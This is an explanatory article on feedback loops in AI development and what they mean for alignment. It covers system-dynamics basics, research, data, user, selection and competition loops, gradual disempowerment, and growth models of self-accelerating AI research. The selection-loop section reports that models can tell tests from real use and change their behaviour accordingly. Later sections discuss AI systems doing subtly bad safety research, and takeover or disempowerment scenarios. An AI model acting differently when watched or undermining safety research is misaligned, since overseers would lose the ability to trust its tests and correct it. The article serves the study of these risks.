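# Feedback loops in AI development: which ones matter for alignment and how they can be studied

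## What a feedback loop is and where AI development contains them

A feedback loop is a chain of causes in which a change in something leads to further change in that same thing. AI development contains several. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading companies, including code for building the next systems, and people who have grown used to one chatbot later rate the answers of its successor. One generation of systems can therefore influence the next, and a fault or an improvement may grow or fade along the way. This matters for alignment, the degree to which an AI system does what its developers, users or society intend.

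### Stocks, flows and loops

At a car dealership, the cars on the lot are a stock, a quantity that builds up or drains away. Deliveries from the factory and sales to customers are flows, the rates at which the stock fills and empties. A stock can change only through its flows, so the number of cars on the lot today depends on past deliveries and sales. *A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) calls stocks the memory of a system.

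The dealer wants enough cars to cover ten days of sales. When the lot runs low she orders more, deliveries rise and the lot fills again. This is a balancing loop: it counteracts the first change. Now take the whole car industry. More production means more jobs, more people with wages buy cars, and the factories produce more still. That is a reinforcing loop, which enlarges the first change, and it runs downwards just as well, from falling sales to lost jobs to lower sales. (Both examples come from Donella Meadows's textbook *Thinking in Systems* (2009).)

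A link in a loop is positive if cause and effect move in the same direction and negative if they move in opposite directions. The loop is reinforcing if the product of its links' signs is positive and balancing if it is negative. The dealer's loop has one negative link, because fewer cars lead to more orders, so it is balancing. Virtuous and vicious cycles are both reinforcing loops and differ only in whether the result is desirable.

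### The arithmetic of gain

Loop gain, written *g*, is the size of the change that comes back after one trip round the loop, divided by the change that started it. Suppose factories build 100 extra cars, and the wages from that work lead people to buy 50 more, which the factories then build. The gain is 0.5. The 50 cars lead to 25, the 25 to 12 or 13, and so on. For a first change of 1, the total is

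1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

The formula follows because everything after the first 1 is the whole series multiplied by *g*. If the total is *T*, then *T* = 1 + *gT*, so *T* = 1/(1 − *g*).

With *g* = 0.5, the total is 2, so the 100 extra cars become 200. With *g* = 0.9, the total is 10. At *g* = 1, every round adds as much as the first, so the sum has no limit, and above 1 each round is larger than the last. Strong loops are hard to measure because a small error in the gain produces a large error in the total. If a researcher estimates a gain of 0.9 when the true gain is 0.95, the estimate is about 5% too low, but the resulting total is 10, half the true total of 20.

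No real loop keeps a gain above 1 forever. Eventually something runs out, such as buyers or steel, and a balancing loop takes over. "Without limit" therefore applies only while the gain stays above 1.

### Why delay causes overshoot

A loop's gain determines how far a change eventually goes, and its delay, the time one trip round the loop takes, determines how quickly it gets there. A reinforcing loop with a gain of 0.9 needs about 21 trips to reach nine tenths of its final total, which takes under two years if each trip takes a month and about two decades if each takes a year.

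A delay can make a balancing loop swing above and below its target, which is worse than slowing it down. Suppose the dealer wants 100 cars and has 80. Each morning she replaces the cars she has sold and also orders half of whatever shortfall she sees. If orders arrive the next day, the lot goes to 90, 95, 97.5 and settles at 100 without passing it. If orders take three days, the same sensible rule makes the lot overshoot. She sees 80 cars on three mornings in a row and orders 10 extra each time, so the lot climbs to 90, 100 and 110, and reaches 115 before her cuts take effect. Those cuts are also three days late, so the lot falls to about 89 before it starts to rise again.

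Reacting faster may not help. In the fuller simulation in *Thinking in Systems*, a dealer averages sales over five days, makes up a third of any shortfall with each order and waits five days for delivery. A permanent 10% rise in sales makes her stock swing up and down. The swings get much worse when she tries to make up shortfalls in two days instead of three, and they nearly vanish when she takes six.

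### Where the idea comes from

In *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) made feedback the centre of a general science of control in machines and animals. One of his examples is a ship's steering engine, which repeatedly corrects the difference between where the rudder is and where it should be. If there is a delay and the corrections are too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, each new correction overshoots further in the opposite direction, and the mechanism swings until it breaks down. (In this case the gain *g* is less than −1. If *g* = −1.2, an error of 1 becomes −1.2, then 1.44, then −1.73.) Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether people ever show the same fault. He immediately identified purpose tremor, in which a patient reaching for a pencil overshoots it and the hand swings back and forth uncontrollably.

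Companies can do this too. Jay Forrester, in *The beginning of system dynamics*, recalled that managers at General Electric could not explain why their appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half their staff. Forrester, an engineer who had built wartime radar controls, simulated the firm's hiring and inventory rules week by week in a notebook. He found that employment could swing even when customer orders stayed constant, so the cause could lie in the rules rather than in business cycles, the usual explanation. This work grew into system dynamics, the simulation of stocks, flows and the loops between them. Lane (2022), in *Fons et origo*, treats Forrester's 1961 book *Industrial Dynamics* as the founding work of the field.

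The statistician I. J. Good (1965) applied a feedback loop to AI itself in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But his premises establish only that each machine can improve on the last, which makes the gain positive, while an explosion needs a gain of at least 1. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, all the improvements together add up to only twice the first improvement.

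Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that readers often leave out. He had expressed a similar view years earlier. In a 1959 lecture that Pablo Stafforini quotes, he wrote that the important thing would be to give such machines "the aim of serving human beings".

### How developers make a language model

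Most of the systems discussed here are large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

In pretraining, the developer has the network repeatedly predict the next fragment of a text and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. A run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific survey chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The outside world influences the model through the text. Claude Opus 5's training data included web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, according to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5 system card* (the document a developer publishes about a model at its release). Developers also shape the model by filtering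 the data they gather, and website owners can shape it by telling Anthropic's crawler to stay away.

Reinforcement learning comes later, often after further training on example answers. The model produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and the developer's algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In one version, people choose the answer they prefer, and in another, called "verifiable rewards", a program checks whether a sum is right or code runs. Outside influence comes through whoever scores the answers or writes the checks. Anthropic hires crowd workers to choose between answers, and uses this stage to train its Claude models toward a constitution, a written statement of the values they should have.

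Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so a test can shape a model even if nobody trains on its questions. Anthropic tested snapshots of Claude Opus 5 from several points in training, including for dangerous help with biological weapons. It did most of the testing in-house, with some outside testers, and it assesses risk partly to meet laws in California and the European Union. Regulators and outside testers can therefore also influence development at this stage.

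At release, the developer combines the model with other software, such as filters and web access tools, and makes the resulting system available to customers or only to its own staff. It then collects feedback and measurements from real use and updates the system. Customers' reactions enter the development process at this stage, as does the work of the developer's own researchers, who use the model to build the next one.

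### Six loops

The six loops below run through these stages. Each could affect alignment by changing how AI systems behave, the human wishes they should serve, or the time and means people have to correct them.

In the **research loop**, AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, which then speed it up further. Anthropic gives each new model the same task of making the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so the 52-fold figure is not an estimate of the speed-up in real training. The gain of the whole loop depends on its slower steps. Human code review has already become one of those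 steps at Anthropic, and it acts as a balancing influence inside the reinforcing loop.

The harder dispute is about choosing what to study. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) cites a trial in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished human papers. They managed the engineering but did not abandon approaches that had plainly failed. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone in front of its own speaker. Anthropic counters the general worry by arguing that most progress is incremental (scale something up, see what breaks, fix it) and that models are good at this. If so, the gain could be substantial even without good research judgement from the models, though it would not necessarily exceed 1.

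The research loop matters for alignment mainly because it could leave developers less time to fix faults between models. If developers need six months to notice, understand and fix a fault, the fix is ready for the next model when models come out yearly, but up to three generations may inherit the fault first when a new one comes out every two months. Models that build their successors might also pass on and amplify their own rare misbehaviour.

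Developers can direct the same labour at safety. In the **safety-research loop**, trustworthy AI systems speed up the research that keeps later systems safe, and those later systems can then do more of it. In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Agents running on Claude closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which is a good part of research. Still, a loop like this would give people more ways to correct AI systems. It depends on the first systems being trustworthy, because a system that did subtly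 bad safety research would weaken the checks on its successor.

In the **training-data loop**, text that AI systems write, or that people write about them, becomes training data for later systems. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the Chinese company DeepSeek did this deliberately when it fine-tuned other models, including DeepSeek-V3, on the written reasoning of its model R1, and those models kept much of R1's ability in mathematics and coding. The loop can also arise unintentionally, because a web crawler may collect a chatbot's answers along with news and fiction about chatbots. This loop affects behaviour directly, because a model that learns by imitating another's output can pick up the faults in that output as well as the skill.

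AI systems also change what people believe and want, and people's reactions train later systems, forming the **user loop**. Training on people's reactions is routine. For example, crowd workers choose between answers for Anthropic. The effect of AI systems on people is harder to observe. If one of those workers used a flattering chatbot for a year and came to find plain disagreement rude, her choices would reward flattery in the next model, which would lead more users to prefer it. Users could be more satisfied with each new model and yet end up with preferences they would once have rejected.

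Developers test, reward, correct and release models, so whatever does well on the tests stays. They intend this **selection loop** to be a balancing one, in which tests expose faults and training removes them, but it balances only what the tests measure. Some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour to suit, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for the international report. If developers reward good conduct that appears only under test, and build the next model on the result, the loop widens the gap between how models behave in tests and how they behave in use. It also makes the tests less reliable, which makes the gap harder to correct.

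The **competition loop** runs between organisations. Progress at one company or state changes the investment, caution and rules of the others, which changes progress in turn. In June 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) highlighted a passage in the system card for Claude Fable 5 about limits on the model's help with building frontier language models. Anthropic set these limits because recent models could accelerate their own development and it did not want to speed up the rivals most willing to break its terms. A stronger research loop at one company had changed what that company would let others do. The competition loop also affects alignment by changing how much time developers have to study faults. Anthropic thinks that a developer that stops alone to study a fault mostly changes who is in the lead, and expects that it would slow down or pause if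 others near the frontier verifiably did the same. A rival's advance may make a company hurry, or it may alarm a government into making rules that slow every company down.

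## The case for studying loops and not only single AI systems

Developers and regulators mostly examine AI systems one at a time, so they can miss some faults that come from how the parts of a loop interact. Suppose a police department has one patrol and two districts with the same amount of crime. By chance, its records show 11 crimes in the north and 10 in the south. Every morning a program sends the patrol to the district with more recorded crime, and the patrol records one crime a day wherever it goes. After 30 days, the records show 41 crimes in the north and still 10 in the south. Each record is true, so an auditor who checked the records against what the officers saw would find nothing wrong.

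Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that predictive policing can enter a runaway feedback loop even when police accurately record crime wherever they go. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses their result to argue that an action can look acceptable by itself and still start a loop that enlarges its effects. The same could happen with language models. For example, a chatbot could pass its tests and then write part of the web, change what its users expect and give rivals something to copy. Developers would then train its successor under these changed conditions, which the earlier tests could not cover because they did not exist yet.

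### What work on single models leaves out

In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (2024), Curtis, Iyer and colleagues ask researchers to treat an AI system as one part of a larger system of people, institutions and tools. They try to connect research on present harms such as bias with research on losing control of very capable AI. Their 15 proposals include studying AI accidents in their social setting and evaluating reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. None of the 15 proposal titles mentions how one generation of models affects the next, so the agenda extends research beyond single AI systems but not yet to feedback loops.

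Regulation has a similar gap, according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026). The European Union's AI Act and the usual proposals for documentation and audits set duties or guidance for individual models, datasets and systems. They do not account for what happens once a good test result helps a company compete. If customers choose models by their scores, developers have a reason to train towards the tests, and the scores then become less informative about anything beyond the tests, even if every published score is accurate.

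Groups of models raise a separate problem. Großmann writes that alignment does not compose, meaning that a group of aligned models is not guaranteed to be aligned as a whole. He cites a 2026 experiment by Shen and colleagues with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. Organisations of several such models met business goals better than single models did, but their solutions scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that nobody had established that the individual models were perfectly aligned, so the result could have come from small faults adding up. The result supports testing groups as well as individual models, but the experiment covered only one generation of models, so it leaves open whether the problem would grow in later ones.

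### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) examines how people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to do the work, which gives whoever runs them a reason to keep people reasonably well off. For example, a government funded by income tax benefits when its citizens are educated and employed. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, it would have less reason to support their education and employment.

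On this account, AI that replaces human labour and thought weakens both kinds of influence. Nobody has to intend this outcome, because each replacement can make sense to whoever makes it, and a firm that refuses to replace people may lose business to one that does.

The loop closes because the economy, politics and culture affect one another. Companies can turn wealth into political influence, then use that influence to get laws that make them richer. Culture also has its own loop through training data. Kulveit and colleagues cite Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023, whose conversations spread online and became training data for later models. They call for ways to measure how much influence people keep in each domain, and for research on "ecosystem alignment", which would concern whole societies of people and AI systems.

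The argument is coherent, but each of its links needs its own evidence. Kulveit and colleagues published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning as a position paper, a format for arguing a view. One link runs from government revenue to political representation. Oil money, like AI, lets a government depend less on its citizens' work. Some oil states neglect their citizens, but Norway was a settled democracy before it found oil and remains one, so this link probably depends on the institutions a country already has.

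Two later works make parts of the argument easier to check. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) uses explicit equations to model its central loop for a person who takes advice from an AI system. The person's reliance on the system is a stock that changes with each piece of advice and affects how much influence the next piece has. A system confined to answering questions for safety could still gain influence through its answers. Because the model includes reliance, researchers can prove or disprove that confinement works under stated assumptions.

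*Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations for signs that an AI system has distorted someone's view of reality or led them to value judgements that are not really their own. It also describes how such cases could add up. Suppose teams of people and AI systems produce work that expresses different values from the work people would do alone. If those teams are also cheaper or more capable, they win the business, and a growing amount of important work expresses values that people do not hold.

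*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) makes the more general criticism that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. It discusses a model by Ishizaki and Sugiyama that explicitly assumes only limited resources disrupt the process. A runaway process in a model without balancing loops is not evidence that one would occur in the world. Researchers need to add strikes, recessions, public backlash and new laws to the model and check whether the runaway still occurs.

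### Processes that persist whoever takes part

The AI researcher Andrew Critch made a related argument earlier, in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), which describes processes that tend to reach the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it hardly matters who is in front. To keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than that person's.

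Critch's main example is a story called the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those without it fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, and their goods are so cheap and plentiful that regulators struggle to show any harm. Eventually people can no longer stop the companies, which use up resources that people need to live. In one variation, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another, the banks automate instead of being bypassed. The ending stays the same because companies compete to produce more in every version.

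Critch calls this competition a control loop. In system dynamics terms, it is a balancing loop around a bad target. A firm that automates less than its rivals loses customers, and the average firm ends up as automated as before. Aligning or shutting down one company would then change little, and reducing the competitive pressure itself would be a better remedy. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, wrote in a comment as tkgilbert that in such cases the structure of a market (whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators) explains more than the choices of particular firms.

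Critch's three stories all end the same way and illustrate what he means, but they cannot show that real markets work this way, because he chose the endings. A commenter on his post noted that nearly all of the stories depend on a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can object. Critch also accepts that some races push standards up.

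The idea can be tested, though. If automation is agent-agnostic, it should depend heavily on how competitive an industry is and only weakly on who runs the firms. A researcher could compare similar firms in protected and competitive markets, or see how automation changes after a cautious chief executive replaces a bold one.

### What a study of loops has to specify

An ordinary test examines one model. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) argues that evaluators should instead follow repeated interactions between machines, society and people, while Gilbert studies a market and the roles in it. Such studies could grow without limit because so many things affect one another. A workable rule is to include something only if a change in it can affect the models within the period of the study. Advocates propose simulations in which software agents stand in for developers, testers and users. *The AI Evaluation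 Ecosystem* takes this approach, and Großmann endorses a call for simulations that test how competition and cooperation between AI agents undermine alignment. A simulation can show what follows from a set of rules, but someone still has to check that real companies follow those rules.

Comparing two successive models barely distinguishes a fault that is growing from one that is dying out. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain some fault, and the fault rate is multiplied by 1.2 with each generation. A tester who puts 1,000 questions to each of two successive models should expect about 10 faults in the first and 12 in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. After ten generations the expected number is 62. If the multiplier were 0.8, the tester would expect 10 and then 8, and about 1 after ten generations. For the research loop, the proposed method is a growth model, a set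 of equations in which today's research output affects tomorrow's rate of research. Growth models can cover many generations with little effort, provided that the multiplier stays roughly constant or the modeller knows how it changes.

Studying loops lets researchers consider whether AI changes human values instead of treating those values as fixed. If users' approval of a chatbot rises from 70% to 80% in two years, either the chatbot has improved or its users have come to like what it does. Großmann calls the second possibility performative target shift. The name comes from performative prediction, in which a prediction changes what it predicts. He suggests, for example, that constant contact with AI systems may make people more willing to let those systems act on their own. Long-run behavioural studies could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would follow the same people for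 years and also show the old and new chatbots' answers to people who have used neither.

That would reveal a shift in values but not whether the shift was bad, since people also change their minds for good reasons. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) finds that earlier surveys of the field do not adequately explain how researchers specify and justify what counts as socially desirable behaviour. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that people reach through a fair process. Großmann thinks this is more plausible than picking one correct set of values, but somebody then has to define a fair process. AI systems could also influence the people who take part in that process, which would create the same feedback loop again.

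**Who adapts to whom.** A safety test usually treats people as a fixed background. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, want researchers to let people, AI systems, companies and regulators all adapt to one another. One of their main tools is the evolutionary game, a model in which strategies that pay well spread through a population. In its standard form, if a share *x* of the population uses a strategy, that share changes at the rate

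d*x*/d*t* = *x* (*f* − *f̄*)

where *f* is the strategy's payoff and *f̄* is the average payoff. If cheating pays more than average, the share of cheats grows, until their numbers change the payoffs.

Such models can produce results that a test of one system would miss. In one model that Han and colleagues describe, people became less cooperative when they saw that the artificial agents around them were cooperative enough. Similarly, participants in experiments cooperated less with machines than with people, and some exploited the machines. A developer who makes each assistant more obliging could therefore make its users less cooperative. The effect can also be good. In another experiment, a few bots that behaved partly at random helped groups of people coordinate. In much of this work the machines follow fixed rules, whereas developers retrain real models in response to users. Han and colleagues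 say that connecting short experiments to long-run dynamics is an open problem, and they propose using the same kind of game to study AI companies and regulators.

### Can safety research keep pace?

In a 2025 essay on "AI for AI safety", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts the research loop with the safety-research loop (he calls them the AI capabilities and AI safety feedback loops). He says the safety-research loop has to keep the most capable systems within a safety range, the levels of capability that developers can handle safely. It can do so by widening the range fast enough, or by helping developers evaluate risks better and hold back when they need to.

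Suppose the best system has a capability of 100 and developers can safely handle systems with a capability of up to 150. If capability grows by 10% a month and that limit grows by 5%, capability passes the limit in the ninth month. If developers hold capability growth to 5%, it never does. A slower safety loop can therefore be enough for a while if it starts with a margin, but in the long run it has to keep up with capability growth or slow it.

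These units are invented. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write the comparison as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*), between what AI systems can do and what people can control. They stress that neither quantity has an agreed measure. They add that a widening gap can still leave an adequate margin, and that a steady gap may already be unsafe.

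The two loops also compete for the same AI systems. Safety researchers need systems they can trust, while capability researchers can often use a system that is useful even if it isn't trustworthy. If capabilities advance beyond the range in which systems can be trusted, the newest systems can keep speeding up capability research while safety researchers have to rely on older ones. It may then be very hard for safety research to catch up.

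Carlsmith therefore focuses especially on what he calls a "sweet spot", where AI systems can radically improve safety but, given the precautions in place, cannot disempower humanity. A pause at that stage would give AI systems time to do safety work. An earlier pause would mostly give humans time to do it, and a later one would leave developers relying on systems that could take over. Carlsmith sees a weakness in waiting for the sweet spot, because people have good reason to doubt that a company racing ahead will keep its promise to pause at the last moment, and practicing restraint early might make later restraint easier.

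Some people think the safety-research loop cannot start until human researchers make a radical advance in alignment. According to Carlsmith, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long warned of extinction from AI, hold roughly a stronger version of this view. They think ordinary human researchers will not be enough, so the world needs a long pause while it finds ways to enhance human abilities. Carlsmith replies that such a pause would be very hard to achieve, and that it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before seriously trying to use it.

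A more specific objection is that companies can check capabilities against hard measures, ultimately revenue or the output of chips and electricity, while checking alignment relies on fallible human judgement. A company that fails to improve a model can also try again, but a serious enough alignment failure might be irreversible. Capability research could therefore be easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people worked on automating the latter. Carlsmith has accepted that this is quite possible.

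The objection is strongest for research into what an AI system is trying to do, and weaker for other safety work. Carlsmith's list includes code that a program can prove secure and forecasts that researchers can score against events. Anthropic's trial on weak supervisors also had a numerical score to maximise. So parts of the safety-research loop could run nearly as fast as capability research, while the part that checks motives lags behind. But the faster parts still need AI systems that people can trust.

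Other critics deny that there is a safety loop of the same kind. They argue that safety research is at a permanent disadvantage, that each advance in capabilities widens the gap, and that only a halt could let safety gain ground. They are right that the two loops differ in an important way. In the research loop, a company uses its own product as a research tool, so a better model automatically improves its research. The safety-research loop closes only if the company uses the model for safety research and then acts on the findings, and commercial pressure does not reliably make it do either.

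But a small share of a very large workforce can still do a lot of safety research. Suppose AI systems supply three million researcher-years of labour a year, running at 50 times human speed, and a company gives a fifth of this to safety. That equals 12,000 researchers who would each do about eight years of work in two months. The calculation assumes that the systems are already trustworthy on open-ended tasks, which is much of what the critics doubt. It also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the extra labour would help most with conceptual work, where people find mistakes hardest to spot.

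### The case for aligning single systems first

Critics of loop research can fairly object that its diagrams are easy to draw and hard to refute. In the competition loop, for example, one arrow leads to haste and another to regulation. A diagram with both arrows is consistent with the race speeding up, slowing down or staying the same. Unless the researcher specifies how strong each effect is and how long it takes, nothing that happens can be evidence against the diagram.

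Long chains of argument are also less likely to hold than they seem. If an argument needs six links, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only about 26% likely. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each link in an argument about catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that evidence for one does not support the rest. They also point out that blocking one route to catastrophe does not settle the overall risk, since other routes may lead to the same result. Several unlikely chains can together make an outcome likely, but only if they do not all depend on the same doubtful link.

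Critch's own story can be used to argue for studying single systems. If the AI managers in the Production Web really served their owners, they would warn them where things were heading, try to negotiate an agreement with the other firms, and work to secure food or oxygen if either ran short. On this reading, the story describes ordinary misalignment in many systems at once. Aligned systems could also help design better institutions, whereas even good institutions may fail if the AI systems inside them deceive people. A commenter under Critch's post therefore called its emphasis a distraction from the biggest problems.

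This is a good reason to give single systems a large share of the effort, but putting loops off until later has two difficulties. The first is that an AI manager can do what its owners ask and still contribute to a result that nobody wants. Suppose a board meets its AI chief executive every week, and rival boards stop holding such meetings to move faster. The board tells its system to stop as well. The system warns that without the meetings it will follow the board's wishes less closely, and then obeys. Every board might prefer that all of them kept the meetings. Aligned systems could help negotiate that agreement, but they cannot guarantee it, and competition law may forbid the agreement.

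The other difficulty is that developers align each new system with data, raters and tests that earlier systems have influenced. If those influences are strong, loops are part of the problem of aligning a single system. Somebody has to measure the influences to find out whether they are weak enough for developers to safely leave loops until later.

Researchers could test part of the disagreement in a simulated market of AI-run firms by varying the systems' alignment and the strength of competition separately. If better-aligned systems prevented harm even under fierce competition, that would support working on single systems first. If harm rose with competition no matter how well aligned the systems were, that would support Critch's view. If the benefit of alignment instead shrank steadily as competition increased, it would be useful to measure how much competition cancels a given improvement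 in alignment.

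## Growth models of AI that speeds up AI research

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open whether each machine would improve on the last by as much as before. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a growth model that can be used to study this question. In his model, researchers produce ideas, and ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Several groups have since applied the model to AI systems that do AI research. They use the term "software intelligence explosion" for a research loop that keeps speeding up with no extra chips or people, and they largely agree on what it would require. They disagree about whether AI development meets that condition, sometimes even when they use the same data.

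### The basic equation

In its simplest form the model is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−*b*</sup> × *L*

Here *A* is software efficiency, the amount of useful work that AI systems do on a given stock of chips, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which it rises. *L* is research effort, which for now just means the number of researchers. The exponent *b* describes how fast ideas get harder to find. (The full equation also has a constant in front, which only sets the units.)

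The role of *b* is easier to see in percentage growth. Dividing both sides by *A* gives

(d*A*/d*t*) / *A* = *L* / *A*<sup>*b*</sup>

If *b* is 1, a company whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice as many researchers to keep improving it by the same percentage each year. If *b* is 2, it needs four times as many, and if *b* is 0.5, about 1.4 times.

If AI systems take over all the research, *L* becomes proportional to *A*, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Percentage growth is then proportional to *A*/*A*<sup>*b*</sup> = *A*<sup>1−*b*</sup>. If *b* is below 1, the extra researchers raise growth more than the increasing difficulty of finding ideas lowers it, so growth speeds up.

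Researchers usually quote *r* = 1/*b*, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. (Multiplying both sides of the first equation by *A*<sup>*b*−1</sup> and summing over time shows that *A*<sup>*b*</sup> rises in proportion to cumulative effort, so *A* rises in proportion to that effort to the power 1/*b*.) The *r* doublings of efficiency supply *r* doublings of AI researchers, so *r* is in effect the loop gain counted in doublings. Growth speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

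*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) replaces *L* with *L*<sup>λ</sup>, where the exponent λ allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. For example, if doubling the staff produces only 1.5 times the progress, λ is about 0.58. The returns to research are then *r* = λ/*b*.

### Two worked cases

Take *r* = 1.2, so that *b* is about 0.83. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.17</sup>, or 1.12, so the next doubling takes 0.89 times as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes under 11 months. The doubling times shrink in the same way as the rounds of a loop with a gain of 0.89, so the same formula gives the total time for infinitely many doublings, including the first, as 1/(1 − 0.891), or about 9.2 years.

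With *r* = 0.8, *b* is 1.25 and each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before, but efficiency still rises without limit in the equation.

| | *r* = 1.2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Fifth doubling | 7.6 months | 1 year | 2 years |
| Tenth doubling | 4.2 months | 1 year | 4.8 years |
| First ten together | 6.3 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

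Taken literally, the equation with *r* = 1.2 gives infinite efficiency in about nine years. This cannot happen, partly because the equation leaves out training time. The thirteenth doubling would take three months and the thirtieth less than two weeks, while a large training run takes weeks or months. Some improvements, such as faster code for an existing model, need no new run. But a company cannot train a new generation every few days if each run lasts a month, so growth would eventually slow to exponential unless each generation brought a bigger jump than the last.

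The equation also has no hard limit on how much research can happen at once. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

Physical limits also cap how far software can improve. If a piece of code already runs at half the maximum speed of its chip, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate that AI software as a whole can still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, or 20 to 53 doublings. In the example above, 20 doublings take 8.3 years and 53 take 9.1 years, so the higher ceiling allows far more improvement but takes less than a year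 longer to reach.

### Estimates of *r*

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency triples each year while effort doubles, *r* is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Erdil and colleagues compared this method with more careful statistical ones, using data that included the progress of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, from 2013 to 2024. Chess is a good case because anyone can measure how much computing an engine needs to reach a given playing strength. Their central estimate of *r* is about 0.83. But research effort is hard to measure, because one could count only the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count grows much faster, which lowers *r*. They may not have found any measure of effort that fits the data significantly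 better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Research presumably does make a difference, so this would mostly reflect how thin the data are.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a large model that links AI development to the wider economy, takes a value of 1.25 from the same survey, as typical of several kinds of software. It allows for roughly a tenfold range of uncertainty in the exponent *b*. (There seems to be a slip in the documentation. It derives *b* = 0.32 from λ = 0.4, but then calculates another constant with λ = 0.14, which would put *r* at only 0.44.)

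For language models, Ho and Whitfill first measured research effort by the number of published papers, which gave a central estimate of 1.89 for *r*. They also tried measuring it by OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency roughly tripled each year. With compute weighted at two thirds of the input, those figures give an *r* of about 0.96. Switching from papers to OpenAI's resources is therefore enough to move *r* from well above 1 to slightly below it.

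Neither count is right. For example, language models use residual connections, which owe much to computer vision, and OpenAI draws on academic research that its headcount leaves out. Academic staff and computing probably grew more slowly than the companies' did, so including them would raise *r* again.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most recent estimate, 1.07. It looks mainly at the compute needed to run a model at a fixed level of performance, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The table compares this estimate with the others, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who divided the rate of progress in several fields by the growth of research inputs.

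| Estimate | What it covers | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

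Most of these ranges include 1, so the data are compatible with either of the two worked cases.

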